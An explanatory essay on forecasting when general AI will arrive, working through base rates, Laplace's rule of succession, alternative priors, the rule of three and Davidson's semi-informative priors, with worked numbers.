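# Forecasting an event without precedent: base rates and the arrival of general AI

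## What is a base rate, and why is there none for general AI?

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an event occurred, or the event's frequency per unit of time. Forecasters in many fields start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. General AI (also called AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. There is no base rate for its arrival because, on most accounts, nobody has built it yet, and human-level intelligence has evolved only once as far as anyone knows. People still forecast its arrival, using methods with quite different assumptions.

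Base rates work for car insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 40,000 drivers in one city and 2,000 of them had an accident last year. The base rate is 5%, so the insurer can expect a new customer from that city to have roughly a 5% chance of an accident in the coming year. The past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable form a reference class, and an insurer who knows the customer's age or type of car can narrow it further. This works because there are many cases, roads and drivers change slowly, and insurers broadly agree on which drivers are alike. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also use car insurance as an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an AI as Normal Technology essay on estimates of human extinction from AI. They suppose that the estimated accident risk might vary by 20% or so with the choice of past data, which is good enough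 for an insurance company.

General AI has none of these advantages. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, follows the usual practice and dates the field from Dartmouth in 1956. From the end of 1956 to the end of 2026, researchers worked for 70 years without producing general AI. Dividing successes by years gives 0/70, which implies that general AI has no chance of arriving in the following ten years, but hardly anyone believes the chance is zero.

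### Learning from a run of failures

Forecasters can still learn from a record with no successes, and Bayes' rule is the standard method. In this setting, a trial is one unit of opportunity for the event to occur, such as a year of research. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A prior is a probability distribution over the possibilities before the evidence comes in, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. To calculate the posterior, the forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

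Suppose a forecaster in 1956 considers just two hypotheses. If general AI is easy, each year of research has a 10% chance of producing it; if it is hard, each year has a 1% chance. The forecaster gives each hypothesis a prior of one half, so the chance of success in the first year is the average, 5.5%. Ten years go by without success. Ten failures in a row had a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if the problem is easy, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, if it is hard. The posterior probability that it is easy is therefore

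(0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.28.

The forecaster's hazard rate for the eleventh year has dropped from 5.5% to about 3.5%, only because the forecaster has changed how likely they think each hypothesis is. The research has not become harder in this example, since each hypothesis still has the same fixed rate.

After 70 failures the "easy" hypothesis is almost dead, at about 0.1%, and the chance of success within the next ten years comes to just under 10%. But that figure depends heavily on the hypotheses that went in. Add a "very hard" one, with a 0.1% chance per year, and give each of the three a prior of one third. The same 70 failures now lead to a ten-year chance of about 4%. The reason is that a run of 70 failures has a probability of 49% at the 1% rate and 93% at the 0.1% rate, so the record favours the lower rate by a factor of less than two. Seventy years is long enough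 to discredit great optimism and far too short to tell a hard problem from a very hard one. Davidson comes to a similar view with a more elaborate model: a forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must mostly have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. (Realistic versions of the calculation spread the prior over every possible rate instead of two or three.)

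These examples have used "probability" in two senses. The insurer's 5% is a long-run frequency in a large group of drivers, which anyone can check against next year's claims. The 28% is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person should be that the problem is easy, given the prior and the ten failures. It is not a frequency, because there is no population of planets with AI research programmes in which to count how many found the problem easy. Degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability, and Bayes' rule links each one to the evidence. Davidson describes his results as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", and the same is true of any probability of the arrival of general AI. People disagree about whether such a number for a one-off event deserves any weight in decisions.

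### Four separate faults

Base-rate reasoning about general AI can go wrong in four ways. They are easy to confuse because all four apply to general AI at once, but each also occurs alone in other fields, and fixing one does not fix the others.

Even a good record may contain no instances of the event. An airline might have flown a new model of aircraft 20,000 times without a crash. The flights are much alike, the maintenance is steady, and a crash would not have stopped anyone from recording it. The observed crash rate is zero, but no engineer would accept zero as the chance of a crash on the next flight. Davidson describes the opposite mistake, in which a person who has seen the sun rise on three days out of three takes the observed share as the probability and is certain that it will rise on the fourth. Statisticians have rules for records of this kind that avoid such absurd answers but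 require an assumption about the prior.

People may also disagree about which cases are comparable. In 2015, forecasters wanted to know whether Greece would leave the eurozone, which no country had ever done. In a passage quoted in Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has long studied forecasting, pointed out that one could treat such an exit as a negotiation failure, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. All three have happened before, but at different frequencies, and forecasters can't calculate which class is the right one. Tetlock thinks reference classes remain useful even for events as surprising as the collapse of the USSR. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this may hold in geopolitics but deny that it extends to AI, where they think we can learn nothing from past events about the possibility of developing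 superintelligent systems. That seems too strong for general AI, which at least belongs to the class of technologies that scientists have deliberately set out to build. Davidson uses roughly that class, and also the class of technologies that transformed work and society. The two classes may give different base rates, and which one general AI resembles more closely is a matter of judgment.

A third fault arises when the process that produces the events changes. A river town might have records of forty floods in a century. The floods are comparable with one another, and forty is a reasonable sample. If developers then pave over much of the land upstream, rain runs off faster and the old frequency becomes too low, even though the records are accurate.

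AI research has changed far more than that river. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 each day of human work in OpenAI's research organization was accompanied by 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents, and that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 90% of the code that the company merged. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports another figure from Anthropic, that AI systems carried out 26% of research and development work with at most broad human oversight in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The companies produced these numbers about themselves, and lines of code and agent workdays measure activity, which may or may not bring general AI closer. Still, it is hard to see a year of research in 1960 and one in 2026 as equally likely to produce general AI. Davidson partly addresses this problem by changing what counts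 as a trial. Besides a calendar year, he tries a given percentage increase in total researcher-years or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. When those inputs grow quickly, ten years can contain an unusually large number of trials, but this approach helps only if the chosen input is the one that matters.

Finally, a count of past events may be biased because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them or ask the question. This is called an observation selection effect. For example, a mountain village's chronicle might cover 300 years and mention dozens of small avalanches but none that destroyed the village, because an avalanche of that size would have killed the chronicler. Every village that still has a chronicle therefore has the same record, whether its slope is safe or deadly, and more centuries of data from surviving villages would not help. The effect matters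 for forecasts of general AI mainly when they draw on the evolution of human intelligence. Any beings who ask how often intelligence has evolved on their own planet will find at least one case, even if such evolution is extremely rare across planets.

### Never, once, and rarely

An event that has never happened also differs from one that has happened once, and both differ from one that is rare but recorded. Asteroid impacts belong to the last group. Nobody has directly observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in AI as Normal Technology that this relationship lets researchers extrapolate from the small impacts to the large ones. The extrapolation is sound because asteroids are a purely physical system. AI research also has a record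 of smaller successes, such as programs that beat humans at chess and Go, but there is no agreed curve that includes both those successes and general AI.

Human-level intelligence has arisen once. This shows that it is possible, at least through evolution, but gives almost no information about how often it arises. We are that one case, so we would observe it even if such intelligence were extremely rare.

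General AI has never happened, and it is not quite certain that it is possible. Brains are physical objects, which is a fair reason to think that a machine could match one, but this is an argument rather than a count of past cases. In his central estimate, Davidson initially assigns a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 3.9% of the 103 AI researchers in an October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews said that nobody could achieve it.

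### Which event is the forecast about?

Forecasters of general AI do not share a definition of the event they are predicting, whereas a car insurer knows what an accident is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades earlier that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the technical literature. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is near to people using different definitions without saying so.

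Some of these differences are large. Davidson defines AGI as AI that matches any human at virtually every cognitive task and costs no more than paying a person to do the work. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that asked machine learning researchers about machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The research group AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that beat the median paid worker at 95% of economically relevant tasks but were hopeless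 at the rest would satisfy the 2019 survey's definition but not the one AI Impacts uses.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a clear weakness in current systems. The forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics in its definition. 80,000 Hours objects in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that a system could fail this definition for lack of a robot body even if it does remote office jobs well, or meet it without being able to carry out a long project. People also disagree about physical skill in casual argument. When Elon Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still could not drive the way a teenager learns to in 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks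 Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Much of that reply would not apply under a definition that covers only cognitive tasks.

If every system that meets a strict definition of general AI also meets a loose one, the strict definition cannot be met before the loose one, and is no more likely to be met by any given date. Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI can therefore give probabilities of 10% and 50% because they use different definitions.

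Survey answers do not always follow that logic. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers about high-level machine intelligence and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. In the next round, in December 2024, the years were 2042 and 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that those who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide, though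 the definitions and the phrasing may both contribute. Respondents to the occupation question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and what a question brings to mind can affect the forecast.

The definition of AGI affects whether it counts as having already arrived, as well as when it is forecast to arrive. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, but the benchmark's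 makers warn against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early champion of the term AGI, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data.

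In Agüera y Arcas's view, the 70-year record already contains a success, so there is no arrival left to forecast in the next ten years. The zero in 0/70 is a judgment based on the more demanding definition, a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and some people reject it even under that definition. The Cybernews survey used a looser definition, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech, 22.3% of the 103 researchers said that such a system already exists. The sample is small, but it suggests that most researchers think general AI has not yet arrived.

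## What can be inferred from zero occurrences?

A forecaster who rejects the estimate of 0/70 needs another way to turn 70 failures into a probability, and statisticians have several. The oldest, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, gives about a 12% chance that general AI arrives in the next ten years. Other well-known rules give 6%, 0.2% or zero from the same record.

### Laplace's rule of succession

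Laplace supposed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The second assumption is called a uniform prior. Under it, p is as likely to be between 0 and 1% as between 50% and 51%. The calculation then works like the earlier one with "easy" and "hard" hypotheses, but with a hypothesis for every possible value of p.

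If the chance of success is p, the probability of getting s successes and n − s failures in a particular order is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The prior gives every p the same weight, so the posterior is proportional to this expression. The chance of success on the next trial is the average value of p under the posterior:

∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp / ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

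The result is easy to remember as the fraction of successes after adding two imaginary trials to the record, a "virtual success" and a "virtual failure". With no data, the rule gives 1/2. After 70 failures, it gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, that general AI arrives in 2027.

The ten-year chance is a little less than ten times that, because each further failure would lower the estimate for the year after. The chance of another failure is 71/72 in 2027, 72/73 in 2028 if 2027 also fails, and so on up to 80/81 in 2036. Multiplied together, almost everything cancels and leaves 71/81. In general, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, after n failures and no successes, is

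m/(n + 1 + m).

For general AI that is 10/81, or about 12%. Davidson made the same calculation with 64 failed years and 16 years left until the end of 2036, and got 16/81, or 20%. The chance of arrival by that date has fallen because six of those 16 years have since passed without success.

The formula also implies that the chance reaches one half when m is n + 1. After 70 failures, a forecaster who follows Laplace should therefore give general AI an even chance of arriving within the next 71 years, by the end of 2097.

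### Other priors and the rule of three

The uniform prior belongs to the family of beta distributions. A beta prior has two parameters, a and b, which act like counts of virtual successes and failures. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is a/(a + b + n). Laplace's rule sets both parameters to 1, but each can be any positive number.

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a general method for choosing a prior that gives the same results whether p is expressed as a probability or, say, as odds. For this problem, the method gives a prior with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. This prior puts more weight close to 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, which suits the idea that many things are either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. After 70 failures, the chance of a success is 0.5/71, or 0.7%, in the next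 year and about 6% in the next ten years.

The Haldane prior, named after the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, adds no virtual observations. Its density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows so fast near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper. If the record contains at least one success and one failure, the posterior is a proper distribution whose mean is the observed frequency. If there are no successes, the posterior is also improper and gives no estimate. But as the number of virtual successes shrinks towards zero, the estimate does too, which matches the observed frequency of 0/70.

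Haldane also proposed a rule of succession in 1932, which is easy to confuse with his prior. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain that it addresses an odd feature of Laplace's rule, which gives zero probability to a pattern holding forever. Their example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but under Laplace's rule an exception would still be certain to exist. Haldane gave half of the prior probability to the pattern having no exceptions and spread the other half uniformly, as Laplace had done with all of it.

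For general AI, the pattern without exceptions is that research never succeeds. If that is true, 70 failures were certain. Under the uniform prior, they had a probability of only 1/71. The record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "never" by 71, which raises its probability from 1/2 to 71/72. Multiplying the remaining 1/72 by Laplace's 10/81 gives a ten-year chance of about 0.2%. Starting with a 10% chance of impossibility, as Davidson does in his central estimate, would not help much, since that chance would still rise to 89%. It would be strange to become that confident that general AI is impossible because people have failed to build it for 70 years. I think the uniform prior causes this problem, because it makes a long run of failures so unlikely that observing one would raise the probability of almost any rival hypothesis.

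The rule of three does not require a prior. It gives the highest constant chance of success per trial at which all n trials would fail at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients. For general AI, 70 years without success give a limit of 3/70, or 4.3% a year. At that rate, the chance over ten years would be roughly 35%.

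That 35% is an upper limit, and the record is also compatible with a chance of zero. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen warn in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) that people have misused the rule by treating three as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in future data. The rule gives an upper limit for the underlying chance, and the actual number of events can be higher or lower than that chance would suggest.

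| Rule | What it assumes | Chance in 2027 | Chance in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | Nothing added to the record | 0 | 0 |
| Haldane prior | No virtual observations | 0 (as a limit) | 0 (as a limit) |
| Haldane's 1932 rule | 50% prior chance of "never", otherwise uniform | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | Half a virtual success, half a virtual failure | 0.7% | 6% |
| Laplace's rule | One virtual success, one virtual failure | 1.4% | 12% |
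| Rule of three | No prior; 95% upper limit | at most 4.3% | at most about 35% |

Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of one rate can lead to underestimating a danger that depends on it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. She was the first baby to do so in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. To work out the chance that she was ill, Smith needed to know how often the test gives false positives, and so far it had given none. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that limit as the rate makes the chance that she had the disorder less than 2%, whereas using a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test makes it about 5%.

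The same applies to general AI. A high estimate is cautious for a government that wants to be ready in time, but not for someone thinking of giving up their pension because they expect AI to change everything.

### Why the prior matters so much

The choice between these priors would hardly matter if there had been some successes. The river town from earlier had forty floods in a century. Laplace's rule gives 41/102 for the chance of a flood next year, the Jeffreys prior gives 40.5/101, and the Haldane prior gives 40/100, all about 40%. With no successes in 70 years, they give 1/72, 0.5/71 and 0/70. The denominators are still almost the same, but the numerator now consists entirely of the virtual successes, which the forecaster sets by choosing a prior.

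More years of failure would barely change the ratio between the two estimates. After 700 years, Laplace's rule would give a ten-year chance of 1.4% and the Jeffreys prior about 0.7%, so the first would still be about twice the second, as it was after 70.

Statisticians often call the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors "noninformative" because they are supposed to have little influence on the result. Winkler and colleagues argue that this label is wrong when the event has never occurred. With ten trials and no events, the 95% upper limit on the event's probability ranges from nearly zero to 24%, depending on the prior. The symmetric priors also put half their weight on probabilities above 50%, which is often absurd. In one of their examples, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent without a serious reaction, and the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. A symmetric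 prior implies that, before anyone received the new agent, it was as likely as not to harm most patients, which nobody who knew the old agent's rate would have believed.

Doing without a prior is not an obvious solution either. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, looked at detectors that have counted no events, a common situation in physics and radiation protection. He found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and turned to Bayesian methods, where he had to compare several priors. Allowing every possible prior doesn't help, because even after 70 failures the probability of success next year could be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly one, and the forecaster would have learned nothing.

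### How long is a trial?

So far we have treated each year as one trial, but AI research doesn't naturally divide into years. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) use two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron, to show why this is a problem. Ada and Byron have observed no earthquakes in their region for ten years, and they want to know the chance that there will be none in the next ten.

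Ada treats the decade as one trial. She has seen one trial without an earthquake, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade and a 2/3 chance of none. Byron treats the decade as ten yearly trials, so his chance of no earthquake is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or about 52%. With N trials per decade, the chance of no earthquake is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter.

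They disagree because a uniform prior over the chance of an earthquake in a decade differs from a uniform prior over the chance in a year. Before looking at any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while Byron gave it only 1/11 because he thought an earthquake had a high chance of happening in any given year.

The length of a trial affects the forecast for general AI a lot at the start of the record and little at the end. Davidson calculates that, in 1956, Laplace's rule would have given an 83% chance of AGI within ten years if a trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year, and 99% if it lasts a month. He thinks the rule's 50% chance on the first trial is implausible, and replaces it with a lower figure based on comparable technologies. After 70 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a chance for the next ten years of 11% with trials of a decade, 12.3% with trials of a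 year and 12.5% with trials of a month. Trial length affected Ada's and Byron's forecasts more because their record was no longer than the period they wanted to forecast.

### A rule that does not depend on the unit

Sevilla and Erdil avoid dividing time into trials by treating it as continuous. They assume that events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate λ, such as 0.02 per year. This is a Poisson process, and the chance of no event in time t is e^(−λt). The forecaster then needs a prior for λ instead of p.

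They choose it by requiring that the units make no difference. Someone who measures time in months should end up with the same beliefs as someone who measures it in years. Switching units multiplies all rates by some constant c, so the prior density f has to satisfy

c · f(cλ) = f(λ)

for every c. Only densities proportional to 1/λ do so. Such a prior gives the same weight to rates between one event in 10 years and one in 100 years as it does to rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000. There are infinitely many of these tenfold ranges in both directions, so the prior is improper.

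Now suppose that S events occur in T years. The posterior is proportional to λˢ⁻¹e^(−λT). If S is at least 1, this has a finite total and can be rescaled into a proper distribution. Averaging e^(−λt) over it gives the chance of no event in the next t years:

(1 + t/T)⁻ˢ.

The method fails when S = 0, just as the Haldane prior does. The posterior is proportional to e^(−λT)/λ. A long period without events makes high rates very unlikely, but it does not rule out rates close to zero, where the posterior's integral is still infinite. Putting S = 0 into the formula anyway gives a probability of 1 that the event will not happen, however far ahead one looks.

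Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to add one virtual success, which makes the chance of no event

(1 + t/T)⁻¹.

They also reach this formula in two other ways. The first, which they credit to Eric Neyman, is to apply Laplace's rule while dividing the record into more and more trials. With N trials in the time T, the chance of no event in a further time t is (N + 1)/(N + 1 + Nt/T). As N grows, this approaches 1/(1 + t/T).

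The second uses a restricted form of Solomonoff induction, a theory in which simpler computer programs get a higher prior probability. Sevilla and Erdil consider only programs that print some number of zeros, k, and then print ones forever. A standard way of encoding these programs gives each a prior of roughly 1/k². After a long run of zeros, the chance that the run will continue for at least a fraction f of its current length is 1/(1 + f), the same formula as before. But this derivation assumes that a one will appear eventually. If a program that prints only zeros is allowed, its probability rises with every zero, much as the probability of "never" does under Haldane's 1932 rule.

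For general AI, T is 70 and t is 10, so the chance of no arrival is 7/8 and the chance of arrival is 1/8, or 12.5%. A formula from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives the same number, though his argument is about when an observer happens to be looking.

The new rule's answer no longer depends on the unit, but it still depends on the prior. The rule assumes one imaginary success, and Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that this makes low rates artificially unlikely. They warn that the rule will perform badly if the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also advise against using it to forecast a period much longer than the record.

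The choice of method matters much less once an event has occurred even a few times, but general AI has never occurred. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile within seven and a half years. Using only the three most recent such earthquakes, their method gives 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Using the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, their method gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%.

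### When did the failures begin?

The 70 years start with the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, but a forecaster could defend other start dates. The table shows how the estimate from Laplace's rule changes with the start date, counting failures up to the end of 2026.

| Start | Reason for starting there | Failed years | Chance in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers begin trying to represent rational thought with symbols | 376 | 3% |
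| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 11% |
| 1956 | AI becomes a research field | 70 | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 26 | 27% |
| 2012 | Deep neural networks take the lead in image recognition | 14 | 40% |

The first four dates and the reasons for them come from Davidson. He also considers the argument that the count should start in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since society began. Counting each of those years as a full trial adds about 7,000 failures and reduces the ten-year chance to 0.14%. Davidson objects that technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world, so an ancient year should count as much less than one trial. He tries weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, so that an average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial. The period from 5000 BC to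 1956 then amounts to only 168, 220 or 139 trials, respectively. Adding the 70 years since gives a ten-year chance of between 3% and 5%.

Davidson's test for a starting date is whether failures before it tell us much about the chance of success after it. The test is sensible, but applying it requires a view about how general AI will be built. Someone who thinks it needs large neural networks and modern chips may say that researchers in the 1960s could not have succeeded, so their failures tell us little or nothing about the chance of success later. But the 1960s will count in full for someone who thinks the main obstacle is a missing idea, since people could have had the idea then.

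A late starting date leaves few failures to offset an optimistic prior. If the count started today, Laplace's rule would give a 91% chance of general AI within ten years, and the same chance of success for any other project started today. Much of the 40% for a 2012 start also comes from the prior. Late starting dates are also prone to hindsight. People single out 2012 because AI has made so much progress since then, so starting there brings in evidence of progress while appearing to count only failures. That evidence may well justify a higher forecast, but the forecaster should then argue for it directly.

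### The sunrise and the limits of the rule

Laplace illustrated his rule with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He took recorded history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and the sun had risen on all of them. The rule then gives odds of 1,826,214 to one that it will rise again. Critics have made fun of this calculation ever since, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that many of them ignored what Laplace wrote next, which was that the odds are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. His figure was for a person who knows only that the sun has risen every day.

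*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) shows that Laplace was joining an old debate. David Hume wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would seem ridiculous. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's famous essay after Bayes's death, replied by imagining a person new to the world who sees the sun set for the first time and has no idea whether it will return. Price also warned that such calculations assume a "previous total ignorance of nature". Later, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan described the rule's probabilities as minimums that other knowledge could raise.

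De Morgan's description fits the sunrise, because what we know about the Earth's rotation makes it more likely that the run will continue. With general AI, other knowledge could raise or lower the estimate. Davidson's near-term figures also left out how capable AI systems were, and in 2021 he thought this made them too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so their capabilities are now a weaker reason to lower the estimate, and some forecasters would treat them as a reason to raise it.

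Even for someone with no other knowledge, the rule needs two assumptions, both of which Zabell discusses. The first is that all values of p are initially equally likely. Defenders of this assumption used to cite the principle of indifference, which holds that possibilities are equally probable if we have no reason to prefer one to another. John Maynard Keynes asked whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has a probability of one half. The probabilities the principle gives can also depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as they did for Ada and Byron. Zabell concludes that possibilities are equally probable only when we judge them to be so, which makes the uniform prior a judgment like any other.

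The second assumption is that the trials resemble repeated draws from the same urn. Both assumptions hold for a machine that picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, makes a coin with that chance of landing heads, and tosses it 70 times. If every toss comes up tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is 1/72. Few processes outside games of chance and textbook exercises work like this. Sunrises, for example, are not independent draws, because whatever stopped the sun from rising tomorrow would probably stop it the day after as well.

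In the 1920s the philosopher W. E. Johnson stated more precisely what the trials must have in common, a condition now called exchangeability. Trials are exchangeable for a forecaster if the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. If ten coin tosses are exchangeable and only one lands heads, that head was as likely to come first as last. If the years of AI research from 1957 to 2026 were exchangeable, a single success would have been as likely to come in 1957 as in 2026, which is implausible because the research has changed so much.

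The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later showed that exchangeability is enough to justify learning from experience, without a uniform prior. People who start with different priors but regard the trials as exchangeable will generally come to expect future frequencies close to the observed ones, given enough observations. Zabell regards this as a solution to Hume's problem of why we should expect the future to resemble the past. However, de Finetti's result does not give a unique number, and how quickly people come to agree depends on their priors. After 70 failures, two forecasters who started with Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors will both expect general AI to be rare in any one year, but one will think it twice as likely as the other does. They would need some successes to settle the difference, and the first success would be the event they were trying to forecast.

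## Can a better-informed prior repair the calculation?

A better-informed prior can correct the worst feature of Laplace's rule, its extreme optimism before any research has taken place. Davidson's report on what he calls "semi-informative priors" is the fullest attempt at one. With his central assumptions and one trial per year, the chance that general AI arrives between 2027 and 2036 is 2.6%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule. But the lower figure depends mostly on a judgment about how hard general AI should have looked in 1956, and the 70 years of failure since then barely affect it.

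Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. This high starting estimate also inflates later forecasts. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that general AI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived yet. Davidson adds a second reason for doubt, that projects of this kind usually take a long time.

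Some of the field's founders were very optimistic. In an online discussion of his report, Davidson accepted that their optimism is some reason to start with a higher probability, though not as high as 50%.

### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four things that the rule had fixed:

- The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures. Laplace's rule sets it to 1/2.
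- The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly failures lower the forecaster's estimate. Laplace's rule sets it to 1.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial, together with the start date, determines the number of failures so far, n.

The chance of success on the next trial is then

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v).

This follows from the beta distributions described earlier. If the prior contains v virtual successes and the first-trial probability is 1/N, there must be Nv virtual trials in total. After n real failures, the fraction of successes is v/(Nv + n), which simplifies to the formula.

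Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1/100 chance of success per year and then sees 50 years of failure. The estimate falls to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks 1/600 is too low because 50 failures in a row are not very surprising if each year has a 1% chance of success. He thinks ten virtual successes make the forecaster update too little, and prefers a value between 0.5 and 1. The choice has little effect if the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 reduces his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

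With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the first m trials is

m/(N − 1 + m).

A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means a 25% chance of success within the first century and an even chance within 299 years. Davidson works backwards, estimating how likely a project of this kind is to succeed within 50 or 100 years and calculating the first-trial probability from that estimate.

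This also solves the problem of trial length. A forecaster who thinks there is a 25% chance of success within the first century sets the first-trial probability at 1/301 for yearly trials and 1/3,601 for monthly trials. After 70 years of failure, both probabilities lead to the same 2.6% chance of success in the next ten years.

### How hard should general AI have looked?

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability from four reference classes, using one trial per calendar year.

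| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
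| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson lists 11 successful projects to develop ambitious technologies. They took a median of 75 years. If general AI were a typical member of that list, its first-trial probability would be 1/76. But the list leaves out projects that failed, so his conservative estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives 1/300. His optimistic estimate assumes an even chance within 50 years. He bases the lower limit of 1/3,000 on the view that a serious field should be given at least a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in 100 years.

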